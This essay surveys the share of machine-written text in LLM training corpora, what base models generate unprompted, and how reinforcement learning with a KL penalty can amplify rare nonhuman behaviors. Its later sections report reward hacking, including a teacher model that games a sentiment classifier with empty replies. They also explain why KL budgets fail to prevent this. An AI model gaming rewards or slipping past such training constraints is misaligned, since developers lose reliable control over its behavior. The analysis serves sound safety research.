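A corpus that covers many years will contain a smaller share of AI text than the latest crawl. About 11 percent of pages in the January 2025 crawl contained some AI text, by an estimate worked backward from Visokay and colleagues' growth rates. Olmo 3's web data ends just before that crawl, and most of its crawls are older than ChatGPT, so its overall share is probably lower still, unless the quality filter favored AI text. The share would be much higher for a model trained mainly on crawls from 2026.

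### Synthetic data that developers add

Developers add some machine-written text to a corpus deliberately. After its main stage, Olmo 3 went through "midtraining", a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens selected to improve its math, coding and question answering. The sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic add up to about 57.5 billion of those tokens. These sources include flashcards made from Reddit posts, reading exercises made from Wikipedia articles, and records of other models reasoning through problems. Synthetic Python code supplies 10 billion tokens, the same amount as code from GitHub.

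These 57.5 billion tokens are only about 1 percent of what the base model trained on, but they may have a disproportionate influence because they come late in training. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer and chat data out of the main stage partly because such data tends to have an outsized effect on test scores.

Other developers use synthetic data from the start. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe a 400-billion-parameter model in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. DatologyAI, the company that prepared its data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these were rewritten English web pages, 1 trillion were text in other languages produced in a similar way, and 800 billion were code. To make the web data, DatologyAI selected good pages and had models rephrase them, for example by turning an article into questions and answers, adopting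 a teacher's tone, or condensing its information.

DatologyAI assembled a mix of 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them. Sirovatka and colleagues don't state how much of the mix was synthetic. If it included every generated token once, about 40 percent of it would be synthetic. The share could be lower if DatologyAI discarded some generated tokens, or higher if it repeated them.

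A corpus can also be entirely synthetic. In late 2025, the French company Pleias released SYNTH, a corpus that language models generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Pleias trained small models on SYNTH alone. Because language models wrote all of its text, calling SYNTH "internet text" is barely more accurate than calling it "human behavior".

### Whether rewritten human text counts as human

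Most of this synthetic data began with something a person wrote, so whether it counts as human depends on what one wants to know. Programs can change a text a little or a lot. Academic PDFs supply 13.6 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's main mix, and olmOCR, a transcription program built on a language model, converted most of them to plain text. When olmOCR works properly, it keeps the scientists' words. A machine translation replaces the words but keeps the order of the ideas, and a rephrased page may keep only the facts.

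Suppose a customer posts "THIRD time ive asked where my parcel is, its my daughters birthday saturday". A model told to turn forum posts into questions and answers might write a polite question about late deliveries, followed by advice on contacting the courier. The result keeps some of what the customer knew, such as that parcels go missing and that a date can matter more than a refund. But it no longer shows how an angry customer writes, what the customer chose to mention first, or that they had already asked twice.

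Rewriting loses little for a developer who wants a model that knows about deliveries, but someone who wants to read the model's 30 percent as 30 percent of customers should count the rewritten complaints as machine-written. Rewriting can also change how often facts appear. If 30 percent of complaints mention an earlier unanswered message, and the rewriting model drops this detail half the time, only 15 percent of the rewritten complaints will mention it. A model trained on them would underestimate how often customers write twice, even though every remaining fact came from a customer.

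If a developer selects pages and rephrases each one five times, the people who wrote them have five times as much influence on the facts in the corpus, while people whose pages weren't selected have none. DatologyAI's preference for high-quality pages makes sense for teaching a model facts and skills, but it makes the corpus less representative of how most people write.

Some pages are written partly by a person and partly by a model. One shop owner might correct only the prices in a generated help article, while another might write the article and have a model fix the grammar. Visokay and colleagues count both pages as containing AI text, though the second owner wrote far more of the page.

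### Estimates by kind of text

The figures below are all shares, but of different things.

| Kind of text | Estimate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents that may be machine-translated | 10.6% | Google patents in C4, which are one document in 4,000 | Dodge and colleagues |
| Exact duplicates, whoever wrote them | About 50% | Documents in RedPajama | Elazar and colleagues |
| Sentences with a translation, originals included | 9.4% | Distinct English sentences in crawls from 2017 to 2020 | Thompson and colleagues |
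| Apparent machine translations | At least 29.8% | Yiddish documents in mC4 | *MameLoshnLM* |
| GitHub code, whoever wrote it | 6.89% | Tokens in Olmo 3's main mix | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Pages with signs of AI writing | 10% | English pages in the July 2026 crawl | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Pages with signs of AI writing | 35% | Pages in that crawl with a date after ChatGPT's release | Bestvater and colleagues |
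| Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text | 24% | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | Visokay and colleagues |
| AI-generated or AI-assisted websites | About 35% | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | Dolezal and colleagues |
| Mainly AI-written articles | 50% | New English articles, early 2026 | Graphite |
| Synthetic data | About 57.5% | Tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, or about 1% of its base training | Ettinger and colleagues |
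| Synthetic data | About 40%, if all of it went in once | Tokens in Trinity Large's mix | Sirovatka and colleagues |

Nobody can add these figures up to get a single percentage of nonhuman text. Some are shares of documents and others are shares of sentences or tokens, which can differ greatly. Google Patents, for example, supplies more of C4's text than any other site but only one document in 4,000. The categories also overlap, since an article written by a language model, translated by another program and copied by other sites would belong in several rows. Some rows describe the web before filtering and others a finished corpus. Generated code and pages made from templates have no row because no one has estimated their totals.

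Even a complete audit of one corpus wouldn't show how much of the text in others no person wrote. Deliberate synthetic data alone may range from about 1 percent of training in Olmo 3 to 40 percent in Trinity Large and all of it in SYNTH. The auditors would also have to decide how to treat rewritten pages, and whether to count a page once or seven times if the developers used it seven times. Counting it seven times is better for predicting what a model trained on those repeats will do.

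An overall percentage also wouldn't be much help with a particular prompt. If the prompt begins with a customer's complaint, Liang, Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 18 percent for complaints to a US regulator is probably a better guide than any figure for the whole web.

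## What base models treat as likely

The nonhuman share of a corpus, even if known exactly, shows only how much probability an accurate model should give to such text. Real models may give it more or less, so some researchers have looked at what models write when given no topic. The meaning of their results depends on whether they took the single most likely text or a typical sample. Both can also differ from the likely continuation of a particular context, such as a customer's complaint.

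### Most likely text and typical text

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, but its probability is still only about one in 15 billion trillion. There are so many sequences with roughly 60 heads that 97 percent of samples have between 50 and 70, so the most likely sequence is very different from a typical sample.

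A language model has a most likely text in the same sense. The usual way to look for it is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely text, because the probability of a likely first token may be split among many continuations. But its output is usually much more predictable than a typical sample.

When several processes produce the text in a corpus, the most likely document tends to come from one that repeats itself, even if it produces only a small share of the text. For example, a model that had learned the OSCAR corpus perfectly would give the most probability to a login notice copied many times in the corpus, but 239 out of 240 samples would be something else. No single forum post would be as likely as the notice, however many posts the corpus contains, because hardly any two are alike.

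The weights in the mixture formula can be estimated from many samples, but not from the single most likely text. Samples from an empty prompt would give an estimate of w(k), the weight of each text process before any context. Continuations of a customer's complaint would give an estimate of w(k | context), which is more useful for forecasting what customers do.

### What models write from an empty prompt

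A base model can generate text from only the marker that opens a document. In 2024, the most likely text that the base version of Llama 3 8B produced this way was a multiple-choice arithmetic question. The text began "Let p = 0.2 + -0.3", defined two more variables, and correctly identified which of three numbers was closest to the last variable. Llama 2 produced a programmer's question about reading the value of a checkbox, preceded by a row of tags such as "c#" and "asp.net". Mistral's base model wrote a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and JetMoE wrote the start of a file of C code. Google's Gemma produced only the opening marker repeatedly, possibly because the downloaded copy was faulty.

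The arithmetic question resembles the program-generated math problems in The Pile, which are rare on ordinary web pages. This suggests that Meta added exam-style material to Llama 3's training data. But the method can miss added material. JetMoE's most likely text was ordinary code, even though its developers had said they added instruction data late in training.

These outputs are all most-likely strings, like 100 heads in a row from a coin biased toward heads. They are good evidence that a model has learned some very predictable kind of text, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how much of that text was in the corpus. The models are also several generations old.

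### Samples from prompts without a topic

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) drew 16,000 samples from each of 16 open models, 256,000 in all, instead of taking the most likely strings. Each sample continued one of 36 short prompts that had no topic, such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the formatting that normally separates a user's messages from the assistant's. Without it, the models wrote about more than a hundred subjects, whereas with it they often just asked what the user wanted to discuss.

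The four families of models produced different kinds of text. Programming made up 27.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and mathematics made up 24.6 percent. The two subjects together made up 22.7 percent of samples from Alibaba's Qwen models and 19.9 percent from DeepSeek's. They were least common in samples from Meta's Llama models, whose most common subject was literature, at 9.1 percent. Religion accounted for 4.6 percent of DeepSeek's samples but less than 0.05 percent of GPT-OSS's. Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, much as Llama 3 had done from an empty prompt.

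All 16 models were post-trained, so this is only indirect evidence about base models. GPT-OSS's tendency toward code and mathematics may come from training to solve such problems rather than from its pretraining corpus. The sampling method also favored predictable text by discarding the least likely tokens at each step, up to a total probability of 10 percent.

Even a very short prompt influences what a model writes about. Kwon and Zou found that openings like "This article presents," led to more text about medicine and biology, while punctuation led more often to mathematics and programming. Few people begin an ordinary conversation with a row of dots, so the topic shares are a poor guide to what these models would write in that setting.

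### Why models repeat themselves

Kwon and Zou also found that 6.8 percent of the samples got stuck in a loop, with rates ranging from 1.9 percent for DeepSeek to 10.3 percent for Qwen. They counted a loop when a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and filled at least 5 percent of the output. Over 96 percent of the loops continued until the model reached its length limit. Some of the repeated phrases were polite ones typical of chatbots, such as "let me know" and "feel free to". One Llama sample repeated invitations to follow someone on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram.

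Base models sometimes loop, repeating the same sentence over and over. People repeat themselves too, but rarely like this, so loops are a clear case of non-human output from models that learned largely from people. Loops could come from repetitive text in the corpus, from prediction error, or from the way a program picks tokens.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied the last of these in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They compared generated text with human text and concluded that maximizing probability is the wrong way to produce open-ended writing. For example, greedy decoding from a perfect model of the coin gives heads forever, although the real coin almost never produces a long run of heads. A loop under greedy decoding is therefore not enough to show that anything is wrong with the corpus or the model.

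Holtzman and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were unreliable for the least likely tokens. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold most of the probability. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some chance of occurring in real text. The discarded tokens may include some that could never occur there, and any probability the model gave those tokens was prediction error. Such errors explain why sampling can produce garbled text better than they explain loops.

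The best evidence for the corpus explanation comes from Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by repetitiveness, divided each dataset into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition. When they randomly hid repeated phrases from a model during training, it repeated itself much less.

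The corpus can't explain the amount of repetition, because the models' output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, so part of this increase may be the coin effect. They also found that repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but a model with 66 billion still repeated itself a great deal.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, argue that prediction error contributes to looping by comparing models with the ones they were trained to imitate. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of its attempts at competition mathematics problems, while QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent. If the small model had learned the larger one's probabilities perfectly, it would have looped no more often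 than the larger one did.

They explain this with a student model that can't identify the correct next step. Suppose its teacher takes the correct step 70 percent of the time and restates a known fact the other 30 percent. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, the best it can do is give each of the five 14 percent. Restating the fact is then the most likely option, at 30 percent, so greedy decoding always chooses it. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, removed most of the loops. But the student still took longer than its teacher to finish, because it still couldn't identify the correct step. These were reasoning models, but a base model that fails to keep track of a story could fail the same way.

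Differences between models trained on the same corpus also suggest that the corpus isn't the whole explanation. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared small models trained on The Pile. He repeatedly took each model's most likely next token, given only the previous two tokens, from 96 random starting pairs. Pythia-160M repeated one token forever from 43 percent of the starts, compared with 5 percent for the similarly sized GPT-Neo-125M. Larger models in both families ended most often at the same token, a line break, but only the Pythia models stayed there. This test gives a model far less context than ordinary use, and Vera Zúñiga warns that as few as nine tokens of added context can change the result.

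The training corpus may explain why loops continue better than it explains why they start. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes that cyclical repetition is uncommon in the language people normally encounter, but that training corpora often contain a lot of repetitive text. Suppose one text in 100,000 comes from a program that prints the same line indefinitely, while a person who has just written a line repeats it 1 percent of the time. After three repetitions, the odds are 10 to 1 that the text came from the program, and an accurate model should give a fourth repetition a probability of about 91 percent. A model might first repeat a line because of greedy decoding or prediction error, then continue because the context now looks like a program's output. That would fit what Pipis and colleagues observed, that models become more confident in a repetition the longer it goes on.

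### Refusals by base models

Base models refuse some harmful requests, though refusal is usually thought to be learned in post-training. In a 2024 test, three base models refused 48 percent of 100 harmful requests on average, and their post-trained versions refused 90 percent. Both groups refused about 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing everything.

The base models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and Meta's original LLaMA with 7 billion. The test used greedy decoding and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The 48 percent is the share of requests for which greedy decoding produced a recognizable refusal, not the probability the models assigned to refusing. A model that put 55 percent of its probability on one standard refusal for every request could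 score 100 percent.

One possible source of these refusals is chatbot text on the web. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, people posted many of its conversations, including refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later and often refused in the style of a chatbot.

The developers may also have put such text there deliberately. The report on Qwen 2, the next version, describes pretraining data generated by earlier Qwen models and data that shows how to follow instructions. Qwen 1.5 may have had similar data. Google's report on Gemma 2 doesn't mention this practice, but it describes filtering unsafe text out of the corpus, which could have left fewer examples of anyone agreeing to a harmful request.

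Or the models may have learned to refuse from people. Replies like "Sorry, I can't help with that" were common online long before chatbots.

The original LLaMA helps separate these explanations because all its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model can learn to refuse without leaked ChatGPT text. But its refusals were short and blunt, while its post-trained version gave long, moralizing explanations. The later base models sounded much more like assistants. Chatbot text, whether leaked or added on purpose, therefore seems to have changed how base models refuse more than whether they refuse.

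That conclusion rests on one old model, which sometimes just repeated the request. The prompt may also have contributed to the refusals, because it labeled the speakers "USER" and "ASSISTANT", and an assistant in a story or a help forum might well refuse such a request. There is also no figure for how many people would refuse the same 100 requests, so the test can't show whether 48 percent is too high or too low as a forecast of human behavior.

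More recent base models can imitate assistants closely. When DeepSeek-V3.1's base model received the opening of a chat with a question about making money quickly, it replied with bold headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot. In conversations it wrote from scratch, the speaker labeled as human was sometimes plainly another language model. For someone who wants to simulate a customer, this is a more serious problem than the refusals, because labeling a speaker "Human" no longer reliably makes the model write like a human.

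### Whether machine text is more predictable than human text

Several recent studies have found that language models assign lower perplexity to text written by other models than to text written by people. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of ways to detect AI text, reports that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models do this systematically. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured GPT-2's perplexity on 200 samples of human and machine text. It averaged 40.0 on the human text and 30.2 on the machine text.

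The gap also appears when a model only rewrites what a person wrote. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three assistants rewrite personal stories. All three made the stories more predictable to GPT-2, but GPT-5.4 increased predictability much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

Model output is not always more predictable than human text. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tested models trained to make AI text sound human. Mistral-7B's output was far more predictable than human text, but the output of BART, an older and smaller kind of model, was slightly less predictable.

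Human text can be more predictable to a base model than the model's own samples. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had models continue conversations, then measured each model's perplexity on its own continuation and on what the person had written. On Reddit threads, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had lower perplexity on the human replies than on its own. The instruction-tuned version had lower perplexity on its own replies.

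| Text scored | Scoring model | Human text | Machine text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed English samples | GPT-2 | 40.0 | 30.2 | Creanga and Dinu |
| Stories rewritten by GPT-5.4 | GPT-2 | 22.8 | 17.7 | *Voice Under Revision* |
| Stories rewritten by Claude Sonnet | GPT-2 | 22.8 | 20.7 | *Voice Under Revision* |
| Stories rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-2 | 22.8 | 21.8 | *Voice Under Revision* |
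| Mistral-7B's "humanized" text | GPT-2 | 23.7 | 9.0 | *Please Make it Sound like Human* |
| BART's "humanized" text (two sizes) | GPT-2 | 23.7 | 26.7 and 27.2 | *Please Make it Sound like Human* |
| Reddit replies, base model | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | Kang and colleagues |
| Reddit replies, instruction-tuned model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.2 | 6.9 | Kang and colleagues |

Perplexities from different rows aren't directly comparable, because the texts and scoring models differ. But the last two rows suggest that much of the gap comes from how people train and use the models that write the text. Human replies were more predictable to all six base models in Kang and colleagues' results than the models' own replies on four of the five collections of dialogue. On the fifth, a set of trip-planning conversations, the four Qwen base models' own replies were more predictable to them. The pattern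 on the other four fits Cao, Valiant and Liang's finding that a base model's uncertainty rises as it processes more of its own output. Some of the Reddit threads may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the human replies easier to predict.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, before modern chatbots existed, so a large amount of machine text in the training corpus can't explain its results. The simpler explanation is that post-trained models write text closer to the most likely text, and much of what is likely under one language model is also likely under others. Creanga and Dinu found that the machine text was still harder to compress with an ordinary file compressor. They suggest that models pick likely words at each step but use a wider vocabulary.

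A model can give machine text low perplexity but only a small share of its total probability. In the coin example, 100 heads has a lower average loss than a typical sequence (0.51 nats per toss instead of 0.67), but almost no samples are all heads. The difference between perplexities of 40.0 and 30.2 is about 0.28 nats per token, which over 100 tokens makes a machine-written passage roughly a trillion times as probable as a human one. But people can write vastly more different 100-token passages, and together those could still hold most of the probability. The gap matters more in optimization, where finding one high-probability passage may be enough.

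### Comparing a model with its corpus

Researchers could test whether a base model gives nonhuman text more probability than its share of the training data, but they would need a model with a public training corpus, such as OLMo. They could draw 10,000 documents from the corpus, weighting each by how often it was used in training, and sample 10,000 texts from the model with an empty prompt. They would have to sample from the model's own probabilities, without greedy decoding or any cutoff for unlikely tokens. They would then label each text by the kind of text process it resembles. If 10 percent of the documents and 13 percent of the samples looked like nonhuman text, the model would be giving such text too much probability. With sets this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1 percentage point.

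Labeling the samples would be the hard part, because a language model writes all of them and an ordinary AI detector might flag even a good imitation of a person. Researchers could train a second model only on text known to be written by people. Any of its samples that the detector flagged would be false alarms, and the researchers could use their number to correct the main result. They could instead count only text that is easy to recognize, such as login notices or program-generated math problems.

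Researchers could also run the same test by giving the model a context. They could take documents the model hasn't seen, cut each one off after 50 tokens, sample a continuation of each, and compare the samples with the real continuations. This would show whether nonhuman text is more or less common in the model's continuations than in the real ones, for example after the opening of a customer's complaint.

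Kang and colleagues did part of this with their conversations, using MAUVE, a score that compares two collections of text and reaches 1 when they are indistinguishable. The three base models with more than 10 billion parameters scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit threads and two collections of chatbot conversations, but only between 0.56 and 0.71 on two collections of dialogues in which people plan trips or make bookings. The high scores support the view that a conversational prompt can select mostly human-like text, but a collection could score high and still contain a small share of nonhuman replies.

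Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo with their own training corpora. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of a passage and examined the next two to four. On a measure of the number of meaningfully different continuations, OLMo's corpus scored 339, while the model's output scored 297 with sampling and 219 with greedy decoding. All three models produced less variety than their corpora under every method of choosing tokens.

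Wu and Farnia didn't separate human from nonhuman text, so their results don't show which lost more variety or whether either gained probability. If the models mainly lost unusual human phrasing and shifted its probability to templates, they would produce too much nonhuman text. If they shifted it to common human phrases instead, the proportion of nonhuman text could still be accurate, though the human text would be less varied.

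## How cheaply an optimizer can reach non-human behavior

The penalty is large when an optimized model regularly does something its reference policy almost never does, so it would protect well against strange behavior if the reference policy modeled only people. But if the reference policy also gives some weight to a nonhuman text process, an optimized model can copy that process completely for a limited penalty, and the limit does not depend on the length of the episode.

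### The limit on the total cost

Suppose that a program that prints automatic notices has weight w in the reference policy, where w is the weight that remains after the prompt. The reference policy's probability for any text is a weighted sum over all the processes that could have produced it. The program contributes w × P(text | program) to the sum, and the other processes can only add to it, so

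P(text | reference) ≥ w × P(text | program)

If the optimized model copies the program exactly, it makes each text at most 1/w times as likely as the reference policy does. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, so

KL(program || reference) ≤ ln(1/w)

The inequality comes from prediction theory. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, uses it to show that a mixture is a good predictor, because the total KL divergence of the true process from the mixture never exceeds ln(1/w), even on an infinite sequence. In reinforcement learning, the same bound limits how large the KL penalty can get.

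| Weight of the process | Highest total cost | Average over 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 0.018 nats per token |
| 0.01% | 9.2 nats | 0.036 nats per token |
| One in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.054 nats per token |

Making a process a hundred times rarer adds only 4.6 nats to the limit. A developer who filtered out 99 percent of a program's text, or fine-tuned the model to lower the program's weight by a factor of a hundred, would therefore make the program only slightly harder to copy.

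The KL divergence from the reference policy stops growing because the optimized model's own output becomes evidence for the program. Suppose the program has a weight of 0.01 percent in the reference policy and prints "Your parcel is on its way" over and over, while a person would write that line 1 percent of the time, whatever came before. When the optimized model repeats the line, the first copy adds 4.6 nats to the divergence, the second 3.9, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.01. By then nearly all the weight is on the program, so the reference policy gives another repetition a probability close to 1. Printing the line 500 times adds 9.2 nats in total. If the reference policy modeled only people, every line would add 4.6 nats, and 500 would add about 2,300.

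A trained model is only approximately a mixture, and its version of the program may be slightly wrong. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that the limit then becomes ln(1/w) plus the KL divergence between the program and the model's version of it. This second term can grow with length. An error of 0.01 nat per token adds 2.6 nats over 256 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. But the optimized model can avoid this term by copying the reference policy's imperfect version instead, if that version gets the same reward.

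In a conversation, the other speaker also affects the KL divergence from the pretrained model. If a customer keeps typing ordinary complaints that would be unlikely in a program's output, the program's weight falls between notices, and the total divergence can exceed ln(1/w).

### When the reward covers the cost

Whether the optimizer switches to the program depends on the reward. *GARDO* (2025), which is about image generators, writes the solution to the penalized objective as a ratio between two outputs. For two kinds of reply it becomes

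odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose that 0.01 percent of the reference policy's replies to a late-parcel complaint are automatic notices that mark the complaint as resolved. The notice gets a reward of 1, all other replies get 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a notice, which start at 1 to 9,999, by e^10, or about 22,000. The new odds are 2.2 to 1, so notices make up about 69 percent of replies, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 5.7 nats. Subtracting the penalty of 0.57 from the average reward of 0.69 gives a net score of 0.12. Sending the notice every time would raise the divergence to 9.2 nats and lower the net score to 0.08.

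The share of notices rises from 1.5 percent at β = 0.2 to above 99.9 percent at β = 0.05. A developer who tested the first setting might conclude that the penalty works well, then lose all protection by cutting β to 0.05.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution for rewards learned from human preferences and for rewards that a program assigns to correct answers. It notes that many training algorithms used in practice only approximate this objective, so the formula indicates what training favors but does not predict the result exactly.

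A penalty in the usual range can fail to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task well. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to score well with a judge model, using penalty weights (β) from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight and without any penalty.

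### How training amplifies one part of a mixture

According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), one prominent view of reasoning models is that reinforcement learning mainly increases the frequency of successes that the base model already produces occasionally. Base models often catch up with their optimized versions when given many attempts at each problem. The formula applies to any behavior that earns reward, including correct solutions, so a rare nonhuman behavior could become common in the same way.

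Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, observed this kind of amplification in small models they had pretrained themselves. The pretraining data included several sets of solved math problems, each in a recognizable format. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers. One model with 150 million parameters began by writing 62 percent of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28 percent in the format of TinyGSM. Before it had finished one pass through the training problems, it was using TinyGSM's format almost exclusively. Moving entirely into a component with a weight of 28 percent produces a KL divergence of at most 1.3 nats from the original model.

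In a larger model with a different mixture, solutions in ordinary language became dominant even though they started as the least common kind. In one experiment, increasing β from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some solutions in a format that otherwise disappeared, but the model still used TinyGSM's format far more often.

Training didn't always amplify the component with the highest reward. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the small model ended up using that format, although its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start. Its final accuracy was lower than the first model's. Which behavior grows may therefore depend on details of training that the formula leaves out.

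Language models wrote the solutions in all three datasets, so these experiments don't show a shift from human to nonhuman text. The initial shares were also much larger than 0.01 percent. A training program can only reward behaviors that it samples, and it might never sample a very rare one.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues showed how an optimized model can stay within a KL budget and still behave unlike a person. They set up a chat between a teacher and a student and rewarded the teacher when the student sounded positive. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply between 0 and 1. They optimized the teacher to maximize the sum of these scores over a 256-token episode that included both speakers' text.

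The teacher was a small network that took Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusted its probabilities for the next token. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty, with a constant weight on divergence, but they couldn't find a weight that worked. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty, or the weight was so high that the teacher learned nothing. One would expect this if a small change in β can make a rare behavior dominant.

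They therefore gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole episode and let it choose how much of what remained to use on each token. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The 20-nat teachers learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Encouraging replies might score higher, but they are longer, so fewer fit in an episode. In an invented example, an episode has room for either five ordinary exchanges of 50 tokens, which score 0.9 each and total 4.5, or 32 silent exchanges of 8 tokens, which score 0.5 each and total 16. The teachers also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for even more empty replies.

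The 10-nat teachers didn't have enough budget to make the change of spacing or guarantee empty replies, but they used almost all of it to make empty replies more likely, and partly succeeded. Both groups used much of their budgets in the first few replies. After a few empty replies, more were likely under Mixtral itself, so staying silent used very little of the budget.

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had stayed closer to the base model, and usually rated that teacher more complex or unpredictable.

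| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was a weak judge even then, but a weak judge can tell when a teacher has stopped talking. Cohen and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI, describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, since a student would probably find the silence condescending. Mixtral is now several generations old, and the experiment covers only one task and one reward, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often it happens in current training.

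### Total and per-token divergence

Cohen and colleagues also trained the teachers further on episodes of 512 tokens, with the same total budget. Although this halved the average budget per token for departing from the base model, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with a budget of 20. The teachers use most of their spent budget on the switch to silence. Staying silent uses little more, so they can do it for longer in a longer episode.

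A developer who tracked only the per-token average would have seen it fall by half while the behavior stayed the same or got worse. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider the total for the episode. The total is also the figure to compare with ln(1/w).

Some training programs do control the total KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues did so by adjusting β, which Lambert says changed by at most 2 percent per update. Their target of 8 nats still allowed a model to switch completely to any process with a weight above about 1 in 3,000. This kind of controller also keeps only the average over many episodes near the target, so a model can diverge by much more than 8 nats on some prompts if it diverges by less on others.

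Measurements of reasoning models also show large effects from changes at a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, used the same competition mathematics solutions to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. In one model, the two versions gave nearly identical probabilities at more than 83 percent of token positions, even though its training had no KL penalty. In another model, trained under tighter constraints, they did so at over 98 percent. On average, the differences were largest near the beginning of a solution and rose again slightly at the end.

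To test whether the few changed positions mattered, the team let the base model write solutions but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the optimized model's choices. This gradually recovered the accuracy gained in training. Replacing a similarly small number of the optimized model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to the base model's level. The developers wanted these improvements, but an unwanted change of plan could be just as hard to see in an average over thousands of tokens.

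### Waiting for something new

The earlier examples involved nonhuman processes that the reference policy already contains, such as a program that prints notices. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues instead concerns an ideal imitator that has observed trusted people's actions and predicts what they would do next. They prove that it always assigns some probability to these people starting to maximize reward when something new happens.

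The ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Shorter programs start with more weight, which halves with each additional bit of length. Programs that predict the data badly then lose weight to those that predict it well.

Suppose one of these programs imitates customer service agents well. A longer program behaves identically until a ten-digit order number first appears, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. It needs extra code to recognize such a number, calculate the reward and search for a good enough plan. If this code takes 20 bits, the longer program starts with about one-millionth of the original's weight.

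Until a ten-digit order number appears, the two programs make the same predictions, so no record of the agents' past behavior can change the ratio of the programs' weights. The same addition works for every other program in the mixture. When the first ten-digit number appears, the altered programs together hold at least about one-millionth of the total weight, so an optimized model that copies them diverges from the imitator by at most 13.9 nats. Real agents would treat an order with a ten-digit number like any other, but the imitator's data include no such order, so it still assigns some probability to the agents acting differently.

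In general, adding Δ bits uses at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69Δ, nats of the budget. The published theorem gives a limit of Δ / ln 2, which is also true but about twice as high. Neither limit depends on how long the optimized model keeps acting. The model can also imitate people until the event without using any of its budget, then use all of it afterward.

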